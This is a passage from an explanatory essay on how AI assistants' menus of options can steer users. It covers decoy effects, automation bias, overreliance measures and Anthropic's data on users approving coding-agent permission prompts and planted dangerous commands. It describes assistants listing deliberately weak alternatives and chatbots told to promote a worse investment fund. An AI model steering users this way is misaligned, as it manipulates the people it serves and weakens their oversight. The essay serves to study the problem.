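All of these effects depend on some quirk in how people compare things, but a menu can also steer a user who has no such quirks. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in a 1978 model of an agenda setter, such as an official who proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject. If the voters reject it, a fallback budget applies. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the further the official can move the proposal from what they want.

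The same reasoning applies to a programmer who wants an assistant to fix a bug while changing as few files as possible. Her ideal fix changes one file, and she judges every other fix by how many extra files it changes. The assistant recommends a fix that changes 5 extra files. If the only alternative changes 6 extra files, she accepts the recommendation, and she is right to, because it changes fewer. If the alternative had changed 2 extra files, she would have rejected any recommendation that changed more than 2.

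More generally, if the alternative is r units from her ideal, she accepts any proposal up to r units away. Suppose the assistant's favourite fix is 5 units away. If the alternative is 6 units away, she accepts that fix, but if the alternative is 2 units away, the assistant can only get her to accept a fix up to 2 units away. Swapping the alternative changes her outcome from 2 extra files to 5, though she compares the options perfectly in both cases.

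In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the official usually can't choose the fallback, which law or custom has set. An assistant that writes its own list of options has more influence because it chooses the alternatives as well as the proposal. The user will be just as likely to accept the proposal if the assistant lists the first poor alternative it generates as if it picks that alternative to steer the user.

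But weak alternatives do no harm in this model if the recommended option is also the best one for the user. If the recommended fix changed no extra files, it wouldn't matter whether the alternative changed 2 or 200. Weak alternatives do harm when the recommendation is also poor, because a good alternative would have been the user's best chance of noticing the problem.

### Typing another answer

One objection is that most AI menus, unlike a ballot with two boxes, let people type their own answer. The programmer can still write "just patch the one function".

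This greatly changes the calculation for someone who knows what to type. Suppose the programmer has thought of a fix that changes 1 extra file, and that explaining it to the assistant bothers her as much as changing 1 more. Her own answer is then as bad for her as 2 extra files. She will reject the recommendation at 5, and any other option above 2, just as she would if the assistant had offered a good alternative, so the weak alternative at 6 no longer affects her choice.

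The biologist has never heard of the reference atlas, so she can't type it in, but she can still ask for other methods if she suspects that some exist. Suppose she expects another round to produce a method 3 units from her ideal, at a nuisance of 1 unit. She should turn down anything beyond 4. Her protection now depends on what she expects to find, and the menu itself affects that expectation. If she believes the assistant has listed the best methods it knows, options at 5, 6 and 7 are reasonable evidence that the field has nothing much better. She decides that another round isn't worth it, although a method at 0 or 1 exists.

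The objection therefore holds only where the user knows what to type. A button that asks for more options would help a novice more than an empty text box, but only if she has a reason to press it, which single-option aversion might have given her.

### Words, numbers and pictures

The decoy effect is more limited than its fame suggests. In its most popular demonstration, students of the behavioural economist Dan Ariely chose between magazine subscriptions. According to Lorenz, 68 of 100 students chose an online subscription for $59, and 32 chose print and online together for $125. Another 100 students could also choose print alone for $125. None did, but 84 chose the combined subscription, which still cost $125.

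Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, failed to replicate this result and several other often-cited ones. They suspected that the effect depends on describing every attribute with a number, so they ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or read about at least one attribute without numbers. In all 19, the decoy failed to significantly raise the share of people who chose the option it resembled. In one study, adding a watery grape drink lowered the share who chose the normal grape drink over cherry from 53 to 39 per cent, though the drop was only marginally significant.

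In one set of experiments, researchers changed only how they presented an attribute. People chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, and some also saw a decoy that was slightly worse than the risky gamble in both prize and probability. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the risky gamble from 14 to 28 per cent. When they were drawn as shaded parts of a wheel, the share rose from 24 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A second pair of gambles gave almost the same pattern. With televisions, a decoy raised the share choosing the option it was meant to favour from 33 to 57 per cent when picture quality was shown as a rating, but had no such effect when people saw photographs of the picture.

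The most relevant results for AI menus come from experiments that described options in words. Frederick and colleagues replicated the decoy effect from an older experiment that had described quality in both words and numbers, but the effect disappeared when they removed the numbers and kept the words. Lorenz also reports that Yang and Lynn, who tested verbal descriptions and pictures in 2014, found significant decoy effects in only 11 of 91 comparisons.

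Assistants' menus describe their options mostly in words, so the classic decoy effect should be weak there. It could be stronger if the assistant adds figures, such as an estimated accuracy of 92 per cent or a running time of four minutes. Such figures look like measurements even when the model has guessed them. But the decoy experiments mostly test how people choose between two serious options, so they don't show whether a few weak alternatives described in words would stop someone from looking for options outside the menu.

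### Decoys among recommendations

Rafai and colleagues tested decoys on a real flight-search website in 2019. The site recommended the cheapest and the fastest flights above the full list. Some users saw only those two recommendations, while others also saw a third flight, the decoy. One of the two recommended flights was at least as good as the decoy on both price and duration, but the other was not better on both.

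 Of the 146,851 searches in the main analysis, people clicked through to at least one flight in 10,877.

The decoy made no detectable difference. With or without it, about 17 per cent of users clicked through to a flight and about 5 per cent to one of the two original recommendations. Among people who saw a decoy, about 2 per cent chose the recommended flight that dominated it and about 2 per cent chose the other one. When the researchers split the searches by device, price, time before departure and other features, only one of the 12 comparisons between the two recommended flights was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance.

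This is strong evidence about that website, but people there had much more to look at than the recommendations. A typical search returned nearly 40 flights, and users could go to another site at any time. Among searches that led to a click, only about a quarter included a click on a recommended flight. The biologist sees three methods and no list underneath them, so she has fewer ways to find a better option if the recommendations are poor.

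Lorenz's own experiment is closer to a menu with an added option that nobody has a good reason to choose. Over ten rounds, participants either made a forecast themselves or left it to a robo-adviser, an automated investment adviser, that was right 70 per cent of the time. Some participants could also pick a second robo-adviser that was right only 60 per cent of the time, so the only serious competitor to the better robo-adviser was the participant's own judgement. Lorenz found that the worse robo-adviser had no effect on people's decisions, either at the start or after they had seen forecasts fail. A single laboratory experiment could miss a modest effect, but the success rates were given as numbers, and decoys usually work best when options are described that way.

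*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online chatbot experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. It used a version of the magazine subscription choice. Without a chatbot, adding the print-only decoy cut the share of people who chose the cheap online subscription by 9.9 percentage points. This was not the decoy effect, because the share choosing the combined subscription did not rise. The people who left the cheap option seem to have taken the decoy itself, which is bad for them.

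Another group had to consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. In that group, the decoy cut the cheap option's share by a further 19.9 points, nearly 30 in total. BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest why. When there were two subscriptions, the chatbot could warn that the expensive one was an anchor meant to distort the user's judgement, which pushed people towards the cheap one. With a third added, it could correctly identify the decoy and explain that decoys like this push people towards the combined subscription, but still recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

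If that explanation is right, the decoy worked mainly by influencing the chatbot's recommendation, which people may then have followed. An assistant that writes its own alternatives could in principle make a similar error, by treating the weakness of an alternative as support for the option it recommends. The evidence is fragile, however. Only 70 per cent of the people who had to use the chatbot finished the experiment properly, compared with 94 per cent of those without one, and BIT warns that under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, the effect could shrink substantially or reverse. When everyone later chose between gym memberships without a chatbot, the size of the decoy effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

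In these tests, a decoy and sensible advice would both push people towards the same option. When an AI instead recommends the dominated option, as in an experiment with investment funds, people who follow it do so even though they can compare it with a better one, so the experiment tests automation bias.

### When a bad option breeds distrust

A bad alternative can also make people doubt the person or system that offered it. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, a laboratory study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, found that a decoy increased demand for the option it was meant to favour when everyone got the same recommendations, but reduced that demand when the recommendations were personalised. The researchers had expected that a decoy might make people doubt the system's reliability, since people expect better of recommendations made for them. A coding agent writes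 its menu for one user and one task, so its weak alternatives may be more like the decoys in personalised recommendations.

In *Social inferences from choice context*, Bogard, Reiff and colleagues studied this distrust directly in seven experiments with 3,328 people. In the first, 402 people imagined shopping on Amazon for binoculars from an unfamiliar seller. Some saw two pairs, one cheaper and one with stronger magnification. Others also saw a third pair that cost more than the stronger pair and magnified slightly less. On a scale from 1 to 9, distrust of the seller averaged 3.41 among people who saw two pairs and 4.57 among those who saw three. The share who said they would keep looking at other sellers rose from 74.5 to 83.0 per cent.

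The same people also showed the classic decoy effect. When the researchers asked everyone which pair they would take if they had to buy from this seller, adding the bad option raised the stronger pair's share from 72 to 84 per cent, even though it made the menu as a whole less attractive.

We can roughly combine the two results if we assume that people willing to buy would have chosen between the pairs as everyone else did. Of every 100 shoppers who saw two pairs, 25.5 would buy, and 72 per cent of those, or about 18 people, would take the stronger pair. Of every 100 who saw three, 17 would buy, and 84 per cent of those, or about 14 people, would take it. Adding the decoy would therefore reduce sales of the stronger pair, even though a larger share of buyers would choose it. In a study that required everyone to choose a pair, the decoy would have appeared to increase those sales.

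Distrust seemed to account for most of the increase in people who kept looking, but Bogard and colleagues measured both at about the same time, so they can't prove which caused which. The effects were larger when they left out 43 people who had failed a question about whether the most expensive binoculars were the strongest. In a later experiment, the loss of trust depended on why people thought the bad option was there. In another, the bad option's effect on choice depended on whether people had more direct evidence of how trustworthy the seller was.

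Users of AI assistants may therefore react differently to straw-man alternatives. A new user might conclude from an absurd alternative that the assistant doesn't understand the task, and check everything it suggests. Someone who has worked with it successfully all day might assume it added the alternative for completeness. Leaving is also harder for users of AI assistants than for Amazon shoppers, who can open another seller's page in seconds. A user who abandons a coding agent halfway through a task has to explain the task again somewhere else.

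Adding options led to more searching in the work on distrust and less in the work on single-option aversion, but the experiments started from different menus. Mochon compared one option with several, while the binocular experiment compared two reasonable options with the same two plus a bad one. A straw-man menu adds bad options to a single reasonable one. Neither comparison shows whether people would then search less because they have something to compare, or more because they distrust whoever wrote the menu.

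The strength of this pull probably depends largely on how easily the user can see that the alternatives are bad. If she can't see it, she has no grounds for distrust but also no easy reason to prefer the recommended option, and she may pick a bad one, as some people in the BIT trial seem to have done. If it is obvious, she may start to doubt the assistant. The pull should be strongest in between, when the alternatives are worse in every comparison but still plausible enough that she doesn't ask why they were included.

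## Automation bias: following a recommendation because the machine made it

The biologist might have accepted the marker list even if the assistant had offered no alternatives, just because a machine recommended it. If so, the weak alternatives had little effect on her decision, and better ones might not have changed it either. Automation bias is therefore the main competing explanation to the idea that menus steer people.

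Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), a study of pathologists, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people act on wrong output without examining it, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The biologist would make an error of commission if she labelled cells with a gene that the model had wrongly listed. If some of her "cells" were really two cells stuck together, and she missed this because the assistant never mentioned it, that would be an error of omission. Overlooking the reference atlas is similar, since she relied on the assistant to tell her which methods exist. Experiments on AI advice mostly count errors of commission, because a wrong recommendation is easy to plant.

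### Other reasons to follow a machine

People can follow a wrong recommendation even if they have no special regard for machines. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. An anchor can come from any source, and even an irrelevant number can act as one. Researchers often use the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), to measure how far advice moves an estimate, where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist thinks that 20 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, hears 40 per cent from an AI and settles on 30, the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way.

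Trust can also be justified. If the assistant's marker lists are right 95 times in 100 and checking one takes a day, the biologist may be sensible to accept them unchecked, although she will sometimes accept a bad one. Or she may not feel like checking, and would have treated a colleague's list the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can change who gives the advice, how accurate it is, or how serious the consequences of a mistake are. Justified trust should fall when the advice becomes less accurate, and people who skip checks out of laziness should check more when mistakes have worse consequences. Automation bias in the narrow sense should depend on whether people believe the advice came from a machine.

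In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues varied only whether people were told that predictions came from an AI or from humans. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, and showed a prediction with each face that was wrong half the time. On average, people's answers matched the prediction on 48.4 faces when they were told it came from an AI and on 46.9 when they were told it came from humans, a difference that was not statistically significant.

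This is evidence against a large effect of the machine label, but the predictions had little influence, which left little room for the label to matter. Half of the predictions were wrong, so someone who ignored them would have matched them on 40 of the 80 faces on average. The predictions therefore shifted only seven or eight answers. Among people who thought they had an AI's predictions, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people made no such difference in the human group. Some people may therefore trust machines too much, although Pearson and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random.

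### Measuring over- and underreliance

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. The table shows two imaginary users who each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
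| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Underreliance | 12/80 = 15% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Overreliance | 16/20 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% |

Both accept 84 recommendations, but Anna accepts right and wrong ones almost equally often, while Beth rejects most of the wrong ones. Only someone who knows which recommendations were wrong can see the difference.

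Even these rates can mislead, because a user who accepts a wrong answer may have been about to give it anyway. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore had people answer before they saw the AI's prediction, and counted only the cases where that answer differed from the AI's. In one task, doctors diagnosed patients with help from a simulated AI, learned the correct diagnosis after each case and rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26 per cent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Both kinds of error varied with trust, so making users more suspicious would reduce one but increase the other. Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign the trust levels, however, so this comparison alone can't prove that trust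 caused the errors.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold for a type of DNA test. The researchers recorded automation bias when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI prediction. This happened in about 7 per cent of all estimates made with the AI. That denominator can make the problem look small, because it includes estimates where automation bias could not be recorded, such as those where the AI was right.

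The overreliance rate may be higher than 7 per cent, because that figure is a share of all estimates, and most of them may have given the expert no chance to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. With 28 experts and 20 images there were 560 estimates, so 7 per cent is about 39. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 140 of the 560, for example, experts would have given up a correct answer in 28 per cent of the cases where they could. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, so some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second try anyway.

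The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, and its prediction influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. Some of that influence was presumably justified. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it increased reliance on the AI, and the mistaken estimates were further from the truth.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

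A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without much changing their accuracy. Signal detection theory describes this by separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

Suppose the biologist looks at cells one by one and decides whether each is a neuron. Her hit rate, H, is the share of neurons that she calls neurons. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other cells that she calls neurons. Her sensitivity, d′, and her criterion, c, are then:

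d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of .50 becomes 0, .80 becomes 0.84 and .20 becomes −0.84. A higher d′ means she is better at telling neurons from other cells. A criterion of 0 means she favors neither answer, a negative one means she says "neuron" on weak evidence, and a positive one means she needs strong evidence to say it.

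The next table compares her work with and without a recommendation, again with invented numbers, for 100 neurons and 100 other cells.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .80 | .90 |
| False-alarm rate | .20 | .34 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| c | 0 | −0.43 |
| Neurons missed | 20 | 10 |
| Other cells called neurons | 20 | 34 |

Her accuracy, which falls from 80 to 78 per cent, and her ability to tell the cells apart barely change. But she now misses half as many neurons and mislabels many more of the other cells. This may suit her if she is searching for a rare type of neuron, but it could be disastrous if she is about to publish a claim that these neurons exist in a new tissue.

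Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead, and judged whether a theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

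Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who worked alone, it was 0.19 lower for those given the plain recommendation, 0.34 lower for those given the recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 lower for those given the recommendation and exploration tool. It did not differ significantly between people who worked alone and people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. The people who explored without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given the plain recommendation.

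Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, because a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss it. It is less clear whether the shift was a change for the worse. The baseline criterion in their analysis was 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to say a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Copying could also explain the shift, without any change in how people weighed the evidence. If the AI recommended "present" more often than people would have chosen it themselves, copying some of its answers would lower their criterion.

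People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their criterion for saying so was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise doesn't protect against the bias. But their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of the task, so the finding may not extend to a specialist in cell types.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have studied cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool, such as a calculator, to support one's own reasoning. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes their three experiments, which involved 1,372 people.

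Participants solved logic puzzles designed to bring a wrong answer to mind immediately. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, people who worked alone were right about 46 per cent of the time. People with the chatbot were right 71 per cent of the time when it was set to be correct and about 31 per cent of the time when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

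The chatbot was optional, but people opened it on more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed more than 90 per cent of its correct answers and about 80 per cent of its wrong ones. These rates are so close that people could hardly have been telling good answers from bad. However, people probably opened the chat more often when they were stuck, and would then have had little to check its answer against. The drop from 46 to 31 per cent is better evidence of harm, because it includes everyone in the randomly assigned groups, whether or not they asked for help.

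The same figures show why heavy reliance can still improve accuracy. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, people who have it get 71p + 31(1 − p) per cent of them right. This exceeds the 46 per cent that people get right without it when p is above 0.375. A chatbot that was wrong on half of these puzzles would still raise average accuracy if people went on using it in the same way, even though they would accept most of its mistakes.

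In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent, though they still accepted more than half of it. Some of the surrender was therefore probably due to a lack of effort. But the feedback also taught people that the chatbot made mistakes, so part of the improvement may have come from better-informed trust. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so they could not separate their effects.

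The experiments show that people accept a machine's wrong answers at a high rate. They don't show how much of this is because the answers come from a machine, since no group received the same answers from a person or a textbook. The high rate also occurred without a menu of answers to choose from. If people who consult an assistant already follow 80 per cent of its wrong answers when it gives a single answer, adding weak alternatives could raise that figure by at most 20 percentage points.

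### A recommendation for the worse of two options

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether having a better alternative protects people from a bad recommendation. At the University of Bayreuth in Germany, they had people choose between two imaginary investment funds, one strictly worse than the other.

Participants received 100 units in each of six periods and first decided how much to invest every period. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent. Ignoring index growth, which was the same for both, investing x units was worth (x − 2) × 0.91 in fund A and (x − 6) × 0.97 in fund B. Fund B was therefore better for investments above about 66.7 units and fund A for smaller ones, however the index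 performed. For example, 100 units was worth 89.18 in fund A and 91.18 in fund B, while 45 units was worth 39.13 in fund A and 37.83 in fund B.

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of people chose the fund that was better for them. Others first had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. When it promoted the better fund, 87.2 per cent chose that fund. When it promoted the worse one, only 34.4 per cent chose the better fund. The results did not differ significantly when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and told people that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice.

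About two thirds of people therefore took a bad recommendation with a better option right next to it, so the recommendation didn't need deliberately weak alternatives to succeed. But the experiment doesn't show that a "Recommended" label can beat an alternative that people can see is better. People saw both funds and all the fees, but each fund was cheaper on one fee and more expensive on the other, so they had to calculate which was better. The chatbot also gave arguments, which a label on a menu doesn't, and it referred to the funds' costs in about nine out of ten conversations.

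People who invested at least 67 units come closer to the case of a visibly better alternative. Without advice, 87.7 per cent of them chose the better fund, but only 48.4 per cent did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the other. The chatbot may have overturned lucky guesses more often than real comparisons, because these people may have been using a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower management fee, that happened to be right for them. Among people who invested less, for whom that rule was wrong, only 28.1 per cent chose the better fund without advice.

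The participants also had little reason to do the arithmetic. One pound was worth 400 units and the index grew by 18 per cent per period on average, so someone who invested everything lost only about six pence on average by choosing the worse fund. With so little at stake, it was reasonable to let the chatbot decide. People might check more carefully before investing their savings.

To test the label alone, researchers would need to offer two funds, one with lower fees of both kinds, and tag the other "Recommended" without giving a reason. If many people still took the tagged fund, that would be much stronger evidence of automation bias. In the biologist's case, the assistant would have to list the atlas, say truthfully that it is more accurate and just as quick, and still tag the marker genes as recommended.

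Greubel and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. With lay advisers, 80.1 per cent of investors chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it and 48.8 per cent when the adviser promoted the worse one. With people who said they worked as financial advisers, the figures were 82.2 and 38.4 per cent. Much of the chatbot's influence was therefore ordinary advice-taking. The bank's chatbot still persuaded more investors than the lay advisers did, by 9.9 percentage points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse one.

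That extra influence could come from being a machine or from writing better arguments. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the AI's advice averaged 6.22 out of nine, against 4.73 for the humans'. Adjusting for these scores shrank the gap in success between AI and human advice from 12.2 to 2.2 points in one analysis, but left a gap of 6.3 points in another. This points to better arguments, but GPT-5 mini also wrote the AI's advice, so its ratings may have favoured the chatbot. A related model, GPT-5, strongly favoured its own suggestions when judging answers to moral dilemmas.

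### First place on the list

Codex and OpenClaw tell the model to put its recommended option first, so any effect of the "recommended" label on users' choices is mixed with any effect of being listed first. Pearson and colleagues cite research on a similar case, fingerprint examiners whose software lists possible matches in order of likelihood. The examiners are more likely to wrongly accept candidates at the top of the list and to wrongly reject those further down.

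*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an online shopping experiment that varied when people saw an AI summary of customer reviews. The 278 participants read descriptions of four Amazon products, then saw either the summary followed by some actual reviews or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated each product at every step. The summary moved their attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but by only about 0.4 when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

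When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. This is encouraging because it suggests that people revise a first impression from an AI when they see the source material. The biologist might likewise change her mind about the marker list if she looked up a few of the genes. Reading the other options on her menu would help less because the same assistant wrote them.

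Participants also ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people often underestimate how much AI summaries affect them. It could also mean that people knew a summary had swayed them and still found it less helpful.

An assistant can make a recommendation look stronger by showing several reasons that agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments behind it. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which made agreement useless for deciding whether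 to follow the advice.

People who could see the two assessments agree followed the advice more often, but were no better at spotting when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more and improved their accuracy, but that improvement is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because someone who always followed this AI would have been right 75 per cent of the time. On a menu, a note that two checks both favour the marker genes could have the same effect. The biologist would be wise to ask whether the checks are independent or both come from the same model's memory.

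### How often users approve what agents propose

Developers could measure reliance on a much larger scale than any laboratory, because their products record what users accept. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which are the agent's requests to take actions such as running a command. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works poorly.

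An approval rate of 97 per cent proves very little about automation bias unless we know how many of the proposed commands were bad. If 2 per cent should have been stopped, users who rejected 3 per cent could have caught all of the bad commands along with a few harmless ones, or missed them all and rejected only harmless ones. If the share of bad commands, w, is above 3 per cent, users must have approved at least (w − 0.03) / w of the bad ones, even if every rejection was justified. If 10 per cent were bad, that would be at least 70 per cent. A high approval rate therefore proves overreliance only if bad commands are more common than rejections, and Anthropic says that most of the commands are probably safe.

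Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a task, a much higher rate than for commands. If people simply deferred to machines, they should have accepted plans about as readily as commands from the same agent. But a plan is longer and gives people more to object to. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something added, so the rejection rate doesn't mean that they catch many errors.

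Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew the right answer. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The other 86.4 per cent approved the command, and because approval was always wrong, this figure is a true overreliance rate. It may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the testers worked in a study environment and had no code of their own to lose.

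The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Habit would produce this decline, as would trust that grew with every harmless command, but a fixed belief that the machine knows best would not. A menu of analysis methods appears less often than a permission prompt and requires more thought, so users may treat it more like a plan. Anthropic gives no figure for how often users choose the recommended option from such a menu.

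## Whether being given options makes people rely on AI more or less

If the feeling of having chosen makes people check an AI's output less, giving them more choice over what it does should lead them to accept more of its mistakes. Researchers can't create that feeling directly, but they can vary how much choice people have. Several teams have done this by letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, giving them a slider for a social media feed, or changing how many actions an AI leaves open to them. Most of these teams wanted to know whether people would use the system, like it or do well with it, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether people check its output.

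### Algorithms that people can adjust

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. This is called algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They earned more money for accurate predictions. They could also use the predictions of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

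When people had to choose between their own predictions and the model's unaltered ones, 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 76 per cent among people who could move each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. The model was chosen by 71 per cent of people who could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles and 68 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 2, compared with 47 per cent of those who couldn't adjust them at all. People who were allowed to move the predictions by 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average.

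A token amount of control therefore greatly increased reliance, as critics of AI menus would expect, but here the extra reliance helped people make smaller errors and earn more. In a third experiment, people who had been free to modify the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later predictions.

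People can use an AI more without checking it less. Suppose that 100 researchers each have a dataset to label, that an AI tool gets 10 per cent of datasets wrong, that researchers working alone get 30 per cent wrong, and that nobody checks anything. If the tool is fixed and 32 researchers use it, about 3 datasets end up with the AI's mistakes and about 20 with the researchers' own. If the tool is adjustable and 75 use it, both figures are about 7.5. More than twice as many of the AI's mistakes get through, even though nobody has become less careful, but the total number of datasets with mistakes falls from about 24 to 15.

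Premise four holds only if people who already use the tool become less careful. In their first two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to commit to the model before seeing its predictions, so those experiments measured adoption. The biologist has already adopted the assistant by the time she sees her menu.

Limits on adjustment also restrict how far people can correct the model. In the first experiment, people who could use the model's predictions as freely as they liked changed them by 8.18 percentiles on average, while those who chose the model with the 10-percentile limit changed them by 4.71. Staying close to the model helps when it is roughly right, but an average across all students hides the cases where it is far off. If the model ranks a student 40 percentiles too low, someone who can move the prediction by only 2 must leave an error of at least 38, even if she is sure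 the model is wrong.

Dietvorst and colleagues replicated their main result with a different forecasting task. They also found that people preferred the forecasts of a non-expert earlier participant when they could modify them, so the appeal of a little control is not specific to machines.

### Controls that do nothing

The adjustments in these experiments did change the forecasts. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed, only some of which worked. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often took responsibility, even if the setting had produced a random feed.

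The worry about menus has more to do with users taking responsibility than with their satisfaction. A user who thinks she set the slider badly has no reason to suspect that the slider is broken. Similarly, the biologist might blame strange cell labels on picking the wrong option, when the fault lies in the gene list that the assistant wrote. But she can check by looking up the genes, whereas the social media users had trouble judging what their settings had done.

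The effect on satisfaction now looks much smaller. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues including Vaccaro, 2025) reports an experiment in which 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had a placebo slider that only shuffled them. Providing a setting raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point in the original study. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users copied more of the original method and also found a small effect.

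The later study also tested four reasons a placebo control might please people. They might expect it to improve the feed, enjoy clicking on things, like having a control available even if they never use it, or enjoy the variety of a shuffled feed. The results supported only the first explanation. People who used a slider felt slightly more in control and, as a result, slightly more satisfied. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. Having a slider without using it had no such effect, and only 64 of the 226 people given the placebo slider used it. If menus work the same way, a text box for other answers will do little to make users feel in control if they never type in it.

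Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, would accept sham controls only when the stakes are low and the user also has real control. They also point out that a questionnaire measures only how much control people think they had, so a study of AI menus would need a separate measure of what the user could actually change.

### One action or several

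*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of options available to 274 people supervising a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or strong wind, then had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but the AI greyed out those it didn't recommend, which left one, two, four or all six available. In the nine scenarios that counted, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed it out.

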